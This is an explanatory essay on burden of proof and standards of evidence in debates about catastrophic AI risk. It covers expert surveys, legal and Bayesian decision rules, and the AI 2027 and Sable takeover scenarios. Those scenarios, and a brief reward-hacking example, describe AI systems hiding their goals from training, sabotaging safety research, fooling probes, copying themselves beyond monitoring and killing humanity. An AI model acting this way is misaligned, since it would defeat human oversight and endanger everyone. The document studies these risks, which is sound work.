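# Burden of proof and the role of intuitive scenarios in debates about catastrophic AI risk

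## The dispute and its main parties

Some researchers and writers hold that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from people. Others find this very unlikely and expect AI to bring longer lives and much more wealth. The two sides disagree about the evidence and about the burden of proof, meaning which side has to supply evidence and what follows if it fails to do so.

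A quarrel in the autumn of 2026 between two well-known writers, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker, illustrates the dispute. On 20 September Alexander, frustrated by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him on X to a public debate about AI. He wrote that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should now defend that position against someone who would push back. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), where he called formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" and offered written arguments instead. Alexander replied on 6 October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). He conceded that stage debates are bad for finding the truth, answered four of Pinker's arguments, and accused Pinker of having written dishonourably on the subject. Pinker responded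 on 23 November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

Alexander thought that anyone who publicly calls a warning preposterous has a duty to defend that judgment against an opponent. Pinker agreed that people should defend their ideas when criticized, but saw no duty to do so on stage. He also held that calling a scenario preposterous was not an attack on the people who believed it.

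### The terms and the two short arguments

Superintelligence is AI that substantially surpasses humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, such as science, planning, programming and persuasion, whether or not it has any inner life. A system is misaligned if it has goals or dispositions other than those its developers intended. Misalignment can be minor, as when a coding program learns to tamper with its tests because passing them earned it reward in training. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or mass death. These outcomes are very different, and a good deal of the confusion over probability estimates comes from people having different ones in mind.

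The short argument for catastrophic risk is that AI may become more capable than people, may have goals that nobody intended, and may then be impossible to stop.

In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, explains the steps of the argument. MIRI's researchers see no reason for progress to stop at the human level. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from scratch and played better than any human within three days. They also expect a superintelligence to pursue goals, and they expect those goals to be the wrong ones because developers understand so little of what their training methods produce. The last step follows from the other two. A system whose goals conflict with its makers' has a reason to keep them from switching it off, and if it is also much more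 capable than they are, it can probably succeed.

Because every step of this argument contains "may", it shows only that a catastrophe is possible, which few people deny. MIRI writes "very likely" where the short version has "may", and most of the dispute is about whether anyone has justified that stronger claim.

The short argument for optimism starts from the same capability. A system able to outthink human scientists could find cures they have missed and make goods cheap enough to end poverty. As for the dangers, people have so far made technologies safe by using them and fixing the faults that appeared. When boilers burst and early aircraft crashed, engineers studied the wreckage and built better ones. AI developers also release one system after another, so they can fix the faults of each before building the next.

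Some forecasters have also tried to quantify the good outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers, economists and people with strong forecasting records. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the panel's experts predict that rapid AI progress would add almost 16 years to US life expectancy by 2100, compared with about six years if progress is slow.

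Both arguments expect AI to become enormously capable, but they disagree about whether people will get to learn from the first serious failure. Engineers can study a plane crash afterward, but a superintelligence that has escaped control might leave nobody able to correct anything. Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines the "point of no return" as the moment after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives even odds that people will first get a "warning shot" they could learn from, meaning an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens them as much as the attacks of September 2001 did.

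### Who is arguing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, who leads it, hold the most pessimistic position in the debate. They mean the title of their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. MIRI says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work throughout the economy, and have written an essay against the book. Pinker, a professor at Harvard, voiced doubts about AI doom as early as 2018, in *Enlightenment Now*. He accepts that AI has real dangers but finds most of the extinction scenarios preposterous.

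Alexander's position is between Pinker's and Yudkowsky's, but much closer to Yudkowsky's. He helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. His own probabilities are lower than that ending might suggest. At the present level of safety effort, he gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity. If they do not, he gives a 30% chance that they will permanently curtail human potential in some other way, such as by serving a dictator. If the 30% applies to the remaining 80%, the total chance of a permanently bad outcome is 44%, and fewer than half of those cases involve an AI that wants to eliminate humanity. Pinker quotes Alexander's chance of extinction as between one in five and one in three, so he addresses only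 part of what Alexander fears.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought superintelligence to a wide readership with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He and Müller had already surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, when some people were alarmed about such machines and others treated them as science fiction (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). In a 2026 paper, Bostrom weighs how superintelligence could benefit people now alive against the chance that it kills them.

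Another group both warns about the technology and builds it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects some of their statements. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They expressed hope for "a dramatically better future", warned that capabilities may outpace anyone's ability to control them, and asked the US government to support work on ways to slow development deliberately.

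Cynics see these warnings as advertising, or as an attempt to get regulators to shut out smaller competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. The usual examples are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. Both have backed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which treats the risk as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and is not worried. Alexander's evidence is enough to show that the warnings are mostly sincere, though they could still be wrong.

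### What experts estimate

Estimates of catastrophic AI risk range from almost zero to near certainty. They differ partly because people disagree about the risk and partly because they are answering different questions.

The research project AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys. In 2023 it asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 who answered that version of the question, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites both figures. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 and reports it in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Alexander, more than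 half of those researchers gave at least 10%, which would put the median at 10% or above. AI Impacts words its extinction questions in several ways, so the two medians may answer different questions, and the apparent doubling in a year may not reflect a change in opinion. The 2023 wording also sets no deadline, so a respondent might have had in mind the next decade or the next thousand years.

For newer figures and a tighter question there is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports what the LEAP panel thought between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked how likely it is that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. It asked twice, once on the assumption that AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers, and once on the assumption that by then it can match or surpass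 the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers:

| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Both rows give estimates conditional on a speed of AI progress, so anyone who wants a single number must first decide how fast AI is moving. In the rapid case, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. The median expert put the chance of a smaller AI-driven disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, at 62%.

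A team at University College London distrusts questions of this sort because they treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, in June and July 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at about 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation, and 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, contrasts the result with the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and concludes that researchers are not especially concerned.

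That overstates the case slightly. A researcher who puts extinction at 5% can consistently name fraud or unemployment as their greatest worry, because those are nearer and far more probable. The same person can also expect AI to do good on balance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers the panel's answers from April and May 2026, 57.5% of the experts predicted a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The London result is therefore evidence against the idea that most researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but it gives little reason to revise the probabilities.

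Estimates from named individuals vary more widely than the panel medians. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, Yudkowsky above 95%, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano at 46% and Bengio at 20%, and cautions that "doom" means extinction to some of them and permanent disempowerment to others. The same person may also give different estimates on different occasions. MIRI quotes Hinton suggesting a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, but also saying in a 2024 question session that the existential threat is really above 50%. Christiano's more recent warning includes no percentage; Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him in September as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

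Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. At a public event at Harvard on AI and extinction, the audience answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before the talks began. Their median answer was between 40 and 60%, presumably because worried people are more likely to attend. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models to the question. Their median was 10%, and nine-tenths of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models agree with one another far more closely than the human experts do, but their agreement adds little evidence because they all learned from much the same human writing.

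### Belief and permission

Two recent surveys asked what should happen, not how probable a catastrophe is. In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology published a survey of American national security professionals, supported by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. According to *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep the lead in AI. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

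Two questions about the burden of proof recur throughout the dispute, and people often argue about one while thinking they are arguing about the other.

One question in the dispute is who must argue for their belief. Yudkowsky and Soares assert that superintelligence would kill everyone, and Pinker calls such scenarios preposterous. Perhaps one side starts with the benefit of the doubt, so that the other loses if neither has much evidence. Or perhaps anyone who states a confident probability, high or low, has to defend it.

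The other question is who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a company wants to train a system much more powerful than the last. Either the company must show that the system will be safe enough, or those who object must show that it will be dangerous. If neither side can do so, the choice of rule decides whether the training goes ahead. A person can think the evidence for extinction is weak and still want the company to show safety first, just as a regulator requires trials of a new drug before anyone has reported a side effect.

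## What a burden of proof is and how a standard of proof is set

Courts often have to reach a verdict on inconclusive evidence, and lawyers have developed terms for this. People who argue about AI have borrowed these terms, often without the distinctions that make them useful in court.

### Burdens in a criminal trial

*Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (Calegari and Sartor, 2020) discusses a woman who shot and killed a robber in her house. Intentional killing is murder unless the killer acted in self-defence. The prosecution has proved that she shot the man and meant to. The evidence conflicts on whether he was threatening her with a gun, as the defence claims, or running away, as the prosecution claims.

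The woman has the burden of production, the duty to offer some evidence of self-defence before the prosecution has to answer. If her lawyers offer none, the court does not consider the exception and the killing counts as murder. Once they have offered enough, the prosecution has the burden of persuasion, the duty to make a claim probable enough to meet the required standard. It must convince the court that she did not act in self-defence. The evidence leaves this in doubt, so the court acquits her, although nobody has proved that the robber had a gun.

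The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. American civil courts usually require a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning the claim is more likely true than not. Some civil matters require "clear and convincing" evidence, and Kaplow (2012) notes in *Burden of Proof* that some people loosely equate this with a probability of 75%. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. That standard has no agreed probability, but it must be less than certainty, because a court that required 99.99% would convict almost nobody.

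A presumption is a claim people accept, or a course of action they follow, until someone gives enough evidence against it. The presumption of innocence is the best-known example, and it puts the burden of persuasion on the prosecution.

The burden can also fall on the accused. In a second case from Calegari and Sartor, a patient has suffered harm, and the law (they have Italian law in mind) requires the doctor to show that she was not negligent. She was not negligent if she followed the medical guidelines, but the evidence on that point is evenly balanced. The court therefore holds her negligent, even though it remains unsure whether she followed the guidelines. Similarly, a regulator can refuse to license an AI system because its developer failed to show that it was safe, without finding that the system is dangerous.

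Anyone who bears the burden of persuasion must also remove doubt about each step of the argument. If the prosecution's case against self-defence depends on a witness who may be unreliable, doubt about that witness is enough to defeat it. MIRI's argument has many steps, so if MIRI has the burden, a critic can win by raising an unresolved doubt about any one of them. A developer who has to show that a system is safe faces the same problem, because that argument also has many steps.

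### How a burden shifts

*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) extends an example from outside the courtroom by the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. An owner wants an investor to put money into his property, and a third person wants the investor not to. If the investor remains in doubt, he keeps his money, so the third person gets her way even if she says nothing. Wigmore called the owner's position "the risk of nonpersuasion".

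To persuade the investor, the owner cites a town planner who expects property values in the area to rise. The adviser objects that the planner is the owner's brother-in-law. The owner admits it but replies that many other experts agree with the planner. After each move, whoever has just heard a good point against them needs to answer it or risk losing. Lawyers call this the tactical burden, and it depends only on who currently seems to be ahead. In a trial the burden of production can also pass back and forth, but the burden of persuasion stays where it started. However long the owner and the adviser argue, the investor keeps his money if he is still unsure at the end.

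People in the AI debate often tell their opponents that "the burden is now on you", and they may be right about the tactical burden. When Alexander publishes answers to four of Pinker's arguments, for example, Pinker has something to answer. But a poor answer would mean that we should accept Alexander's conclusion by default only if Pinker had the burden of persuasion, and he cannot acquire that burden through an exchange of essays.

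Presumptions also shift burdens, and each side can usually find one in its favour. *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) traces the modern discussion to Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop. Whately thought there was a presumption in favour of every existing institution, so anyone who wanted a change had to argue for it. He meant that existing institutions stood until someone gave a sufficient reason against them, not that they were probably good. He also saw that a reformer could reverse the burden by arguing that every restriction is in itself an evil, so whoever defends one must show that it is needed.

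Both sides in the dispute about AI can claim a presumption in their favor. Building a superintelligence would be an enormous change, and a law against building one would be a restriction. Whately relied on common sense to decide which presumption is stronger, but this helps little when the two sides' common sense differs.

### Three meanings of one phrase

"The burden of proof is on you" can be a rule about who has to speak next in a discussion. Walton, a philosopher who studied everyday argument for much of his career, treated presumptions as moves in a conversation. One person puts forward a claim that would be useful to the argument, and the other can reject it. If the other person doesn't, both treat it as settled until someone gives a good reason to withdraw it. This lets people make progress on subjects where they can prove very little.

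Godden and Walton point out a weakness in the scheme. Someone who asserts a claim has to defend it, but someone who merely presumes it can use it in the same way without defending it. Everyone therefore has a motive to presume as much as possible, and a shrewd opponent has a motive to refuse every presumption. Courts avoid the problem because a judge can impose the rules. Alfred Sidgwick, who criticised Whately's approach in 1884, observed that ordinary argument has no such authority. Demanding proof is asking a favour, and the only consequence of refusing is that the audience remains unconvinced and may suspect an empty boast. Alexander, for example, could not oblige Pinker to debate him and could only hope that readers would think less of Pinker for refusing.

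The phrase can also be a claim about evidence: an improbable claim needs strong evidence before anyone should believe it. Probability theory makes this exact. The prior is the probability of the claim before the evidence under discussion, and the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if its rival is. Expressed as odds, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

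If a claim has a prior probability of one in a thousand, its odds are 1 to 999. Evidence that is 100 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false raises the odds to 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%. This likelihood ratio would have to exceed 999 to raise the probability above 50%. The calculation doesn't require anyone to speak first or make either side the winner by default, and it applies equally to a person thinking alone.

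The psychologists Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, argue that courts and ordinary discussions differ in purpose. A court has to make a practical decision, whereas people in a critical discussion often want only to raise or lower their degree of belief. They can end the discussion 30% confident in a claim without having to decide anything. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* defends the legal model against them, arguing that trials and everyday disputes share a structure. Wigmore's example of the investor supports that defence, but only because the investor has to decide what to do with his money. If he were only curious about property values, he could remain in doubt and neither the owner nor the adviser would have lost the argument.

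The same approach helps with the argument from ignorance, which takes the form "nobody has proved that it is dangerous, so it is safe". Textbooks list it as a fallacy, but Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that some versions are legitimate and that the textbook examples are merely weak. The argument's strength depends on how likely the danger would be to have been detected if it existed. Suppose that 10% of systems of some kind are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and never raises a false alarm. A system that passes has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If the test catches only 20% of the dangerous ones, that chance is still about 8%. The good behaviour of present AI systems is therefore evidence about future ones only to the extent that the danger, if real, would already be visible.

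Finally, "burden of proof" can mean a rule for acting under doubt, which determines what happens if nobody proves anything. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought that presumptions were rules of this kind. As Godden and Walton explain, her presumption rules are for people who must act despite missing or conflicting facts. Given one fact, they are to proceed as if another were true unless they learn something that rebuts it. Many courts, for instance, treat a person who has been missing for seven years as dead so that the family can settle the estate, though people with no business before the court can remain undecided about whether the person is dead.

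Ullmann-Margalit also pointed out that the need to decide does not show which way to decide. A presumption needs its own justification, which can be epistemic (it is usually true), moral (one mistake is worse than the other) or procedural (it helps the process work). The argument "you have not proved that this system is dangerous, so the company may build it" therefore relies on an unstated premise that doubt should favour building.

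### The threshold for action

A simple calculation can show how much doubt is too much when deciding whether to allow something. Suppose a regulator must allow or block a project that is either harmless or harmful, and the probability that it is harmful is *p*. Blocking a harmless project causes a loss of *B*, the benefits people would have received. Allowing a harmful project causes a loss of *H*. Correct decisions cause no loss.

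| | Project is harmless | Project is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | *H* |
| Block | *B* | 0 |

If the regulator allows the project, the expected loss is *pH*. If the regulator blocks it, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to:

block when *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

When *B* and *H* are equal, the threshold is 50%. This is the civil standard, which Kaplow notes that courts and commentators defend by treating the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. When *H* is 99 times *B*, the threshold is 1%, so a regulator who is 98% sure that the project is harmless would still be right to block it.

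Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, reasons in the same way about someone deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. The skater thinks there is a 20% chance that the ice will break. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, he should skate. But if falling in would be ten times as bad as skating would be good, the highest chance of breaking he should accept drops from 50% to one in eleven, or about 9%. He should then stay off the ice, even though he thinks it will probably hold.

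Only the ratio of *H* to *B* matters, so making both kinds of mistake ten times worse leaves the standard unchanged. Kaplow makes this point against the usual defence of the criminal standard, which is that the stakes are high. Similarly, saying that the stakes with superintelligence are enormous is not enough to set the standard, because the benefits optimists hope for make *B* very large too.

The formula also shows how large *H* must be relative to *B* for blocking to be right at a given probability. The LEAP panel's median estimates for 2100 are 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. If a single decision carried all of that risk, blocking would be right at 2% only if *H* were more than 49 times *B*, and at 10% only if it were more than nine times *B*. No single decision carries all of it, so a regulator would need to know how much risk one project adds, and whether blocking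 it would prevent the harm or merely leave a rival to cause it.

### When waiting is possible

The regulator can often make a third choice and delay the project while people study it. Delay sacrifices less than giving up the benefits for good, so the threshold for choosing it is lower.

If *B* is 100 and *H* is 900, the threshold for a permanent block is 10%. Suppose a year's delay would reduce the benefit by only 10, and a year of study would reveal for certain whether the project is harmful. Replacing *B* with 10 gives 10/910, so delay is better than going ahead at once if the probability of harm exceeds about 1.1%. At a 5% probability of harm, a regulator should therefore wait a year if possible, but allow the project if the only alternative is a permanent block.

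Most studies are less conclusive than that. If the year's work would catch only a fraction *q* of harmful projects, and never wrongly flags a harmless one, then delay prevents only *qH* of the damage. The threshold becomes *D* / (*D* + *qH*), where *D* is the loss from delay. If the study would catch half of the harmful projects, the threshold is about 2.2%. If it would catch one in ten, the threshold is back at 10%, and the option to wait doesn't help the regulator. If it would catch none, delay isn't worthwhile at any probability of harm. A proposal to pause AI development is therefore much stronger if it lists what researchers would find out during the pause.

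### What a standard does to people's behaviour

Kaplow's main complaint is that lawyers have set standards of proof by asking how probable guilt or liability should be, when they should ask what consequences each standard would have. Similarly, a sensible doctor deciding whether to operate considers how surgery would affect both patients who need it and patients who don't, rather than operating on everyone who is more than 50% likely to be ill.

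In Kaplow's analysis, decisions about licences and drug approvals are the legal decisions most like the doctor's. The official has to weigh how common harmful proposals are, how strongly the evidence suggests that this one is harmful, and how much harm a ban would prevent or benefit it would lose. Together these give the same threshold formula, with the probability split into a prior and the evidence. Suppose one proposal in a hundred is harmful, and this one has a warning sign 20 times as common among harmful proposals as among harmless ones. The odds that it is harmful are then 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. A court using a more-likely-than-not standard would allow the proposal, but under the formula it should be stopped if *H* is nine times *B*. Kaplow's own example is the driving test, where an examiner should require much more assurance from someone who will be driving hazardous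 substances.

All this takes the proposals as given, but a standard also affects what people attempt. When courts punish past conduct, a lower standard deters some people from harmful acts by making them more likely to be held liable. It also discourages some harmless acts, because innocent people fear being held liable by mistake, which Kaplow calls chilling. The best standard depends on how many harmful and harmless acts a change in the standard would prevent, and on how much those acts matter. If a harmful act does extreme damage and is easy to deter, and few useful activities resemble it, weak evidence should be enough to hold someone liable.

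A higher standard of proof can even increase the number of wrongful findings of liability, because weaker deterrence leads to more crimes, which lead to more investigations and more chances to accuse the wrong person. Counting correct verdicts is also a poor way to judge a standard, because if the law deterred every crime and courts still made rare mistakes, everyone they held liable would be innocent.

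Decisions about permission can also have these effects. A drug company deciding whether to fund research has to consider what the regulator will require. An AI developer under a similar rule would have a reason to gather safety evidence early or to avoid designs that are hard to test, and some worthwhile projects would never start. The simple formula leaves out these effects, so it gives the right answer for a single proposal already before the regulator, but a legislature setting a rule for future proposals would also have to estimate how developers would respond.

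### Whether scientists can leave the costs to others

The argument from inductive risk is an objection to dividing the work so that scientists find the probability and politicians judge how bad each mistake would be. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner 1953) presents a version with three premises. The first is that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. The second is that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. The third is that how strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner concludes that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science.

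Rudner compares the claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Anyone would want more confidence in the claim about the drug. He also wonders what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project scientists required before they set off the first atomic bomb, and whether they thought about the decision in those terms at all.

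The philosopher Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 and extended it to choices researchers make long before they reach a conclusion. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists had to classify slides of rat liver, some of which were ambiguous. Calling the ambiguous slides malignant makes a false alarm more likely but a missed danger less likely. AI evaluators face similar choices when they decide whether a model's odd answer counts as deception or error.

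Jeffrey rejects the premise that scientists accept hypotheses. He argues that they should report probabilities and leave acceptance to the people who have to act. On the same evidence, a batch of polio vaccine may be safe enough for a vet to give to pet monkeys but not for a doctor to give to children. A scientist who declares the vaccine safe has to choose between the vet's standard and the doctor's. If the scientist reports the probability that it is free of live virus, the vet and the doctor can each decide based on their own stakes.

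Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that a scientist who reports that the probability is *p* has accepted the hypothesis that it is *p*, and so must have judged the evidence for that hypothesis strong enough. Jeffrey answers that accepting this hypothesis is no more a scientist's business than accepting any other. He concedes that his view has serious difficulties: it needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers probability, it would be hard to follow in practice, and it does not look much like science, since physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations as laws without probabilities.

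Jeffrey's advice is mostly good for catastrophic AI risk. An expert who says "5%" is more useful than one who says "safe" or "dangerous", because an investor, a regulator and a worried parent can all use the number. But producing the number still requires value judgments about what counts as a catastrophe, which ambiguous test results to treat as warnings, and when to stop looking for more evidence. Experts can reduce this problem by publishing those choices with the estimate, so that readers who weigh false alarms and missed dangers differently can adjust it.

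### Replacing burdens with priors and costs

If the right decision depends on a prior, some evidence and the harm from each kind of error, people can discuss those directly without the phrase "burden of proof". Some people in the AI debate would prefer to do so. They complain that the phrase hides a choice of comparison. Someone who puts the burden on those who want a pause may be thinking of AI as another new technology, most of which turned out well, while someone who puts it on the developers may be thinking of AI as a meteor on its way to Earth. Either comparison might be defensible, but the phrase lets people avoid defending it. It also tends to stop the conversation by implying that one side has nothing left to do.

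A more general objection applies to any uneven burden of proof. Dare and Kingsbury (2008) describe a common view, found in critical-thinking textbooks, that in almost every argument one side must prove its claim or the other wins by default. Aijaz et al. set out a sceptical argument that deliberation goes best if everyone's confidence in a claim matches the total evidence for it. On this argument, people should be agnostic to the extent that the evidence is unclear, so no position wins by default.

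This seems right for questions of belief. Neither Pinker nor Yudkowsky starts with an advantage merely because the other has failed to prove something. Stating a prior does not end the argument, since an opponent can reply that theirs is different, but it gives each of them a specific comparison class and number to defend.

The proposal is incomplete for questions of action. Suppose a regulator has two advisers. One thinks that a new system has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a catastrophe would be 20 times as bad as losing the system's benefits. Her threshold is about 4.8%, so she would allow the system. The other thinks that the chance is 20% and that a catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as the loss. His threshold is about 0.1%, so he would block it. Both have stated their priors and costs and explained their reasons, but neither has changed their mind, and the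 regulator still has to give the company an answer on Monday.

If the regulator averages the two estimates or polls more people, the result may depend on who is polled, since the Harvard audience and the AI Impacts researchers gave very different estimates on much the same question. Some decision rules need no probabilities. One is minimax, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. With the values in the table above, it blocks the project whenever *H* is larger than *B*, however unlikely the harm. Jeffrey thought minimax too pessimistic for general use because it treats nature as an opponent who has studied what we fear. He accepted that extreme caution is sometimes wise but admitted that he couldn't say when. The precautionary principle is partly an attempt to specify this.

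If the regulator adopts no rule for cases where the evidence is insufficient, there will still be a default outcome, even if nobody chose it or calls it a burden of proof. Either the company will train the system because nobody stopped it, or its application will lapse because nobody signed it. The side that loses because the evidence was insufficient bears the burden of persuasion.

A burden of proof is most useful, then, when people cannot agree on the probability or on the costs. Justifying one still requires some agreement, but much less than the formula does. Jurors who differ over how many guilty people should go free to spare one innocent can all accept that a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal, and so accept an acquittal even when half of them think the defendant did it. It also helps that the rule was in place before the trial, when nobody knew whom it would favour.

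## What stories of catastrophe and of flourishing are meant to show

The threshold formula requires a probability of harm, which can't be estimated from past cases because no superintelligence has existed yet. People on both sides have instead written scenarios, concrete stories of how events could unfold. Readers often take these stories as predictions, though several of the writers didn't intend them that way.

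### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025). The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to speed up its research, while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, tries to keep up. By early 2026 OpenBrain is improving its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal its latest model, which makes both governments less willing to slow down. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which reasons in strings of numbers that people cannot read, and is making a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week.

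OpenBrain's training made Agent-4 misaligned. Most of it rewarded success at difficult tasks. A small part rewarded honesty, but on most questions the trainers could not tell honest answers from answers that only looked honest. The resulting system wants to continue AI research, gain influence and avoid shutdown, and it cares about people roughly as much as people care about insects. When OpenBrain saw problems in an earlier model, its general attitude was that its methods seemed to work, so "the burden of proof is therefore on any naysayers to justify their naysaying".

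Researchers then find that copies of Agent-4 do better on some safety tasks when random noise is added to them, as if the system had been sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover, although they also give false alarms. In October 2027 someone leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company managers and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent only two months behind.

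In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Those in favour argued that the evidence was inconclusive, which in effect put the burden of persuasion on the researchers who wanted to stop. OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 slightly and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims. Agent-5 gains influence mostly by ordinary means, such as giving officials excellent advice and lobbying for more freedom. By the end of 2027 people have lost their last realistic chance of regaining control, though hardly anyone notices.

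In 2028 the United States and China, each urged on by its own AI, fill special zones with robot factories and weapons. The next year they agree to replace both AIs with a joint one, Consensus-1, which they believe will serve both nations. But the Chinese AI is misaligned too, and the two systems have designed Consensus-1 to serve themselves. For a while life is wonderful, with cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. In mid-2030, when the robot economy needs the land people live on, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

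### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares devote the middle part of their book to a different story. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the story is set in the near future, when a company called Galvanic finishes training an advanced reasoning model named Sable. Galvanic's engineers run Sable overnight for sixteen hours on a large collection of math problems, using a new technique that lets it think on a huge number of chips at once. During the run, Sable works out that its aims differ from Galvanic's and that further training could change its aims. It finds a way to solve problems that leaves those aims intact.

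After Galvanic releases the model, Sable copies itself onto computers that nobody monitors, where it acquires money and human helpers. It still needs people to run power stations and factories, so it cannot kill everyone. It releases an engineered virus that leaves the survivors short of workers and desperate for medical help, so they hand more and more work and computing power to AI. Eventually Sable becomes intelligent enough to build what it needs without them, and everyone dies as it uses up the Earth.

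A video version of the book's Sable scenario changes parts of it. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the book gives Sable some abilities that today's best models lack but could plausibly gain within a few years, such as reasoning in raw numbers. The video also drops the several waves of the pandemic to keep the plot simple.

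### Losing control gradually

The first half of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a failure unlike either story. Christiano thinks a sudden takeover by a single malicious machine is probably the wrong picture. He starts from the claim that machine learning is good at achieving whatever people can measure. People can measure reported crimes more easily than actual safety, for instance, and what customers buy more easily than whether it does them any good.

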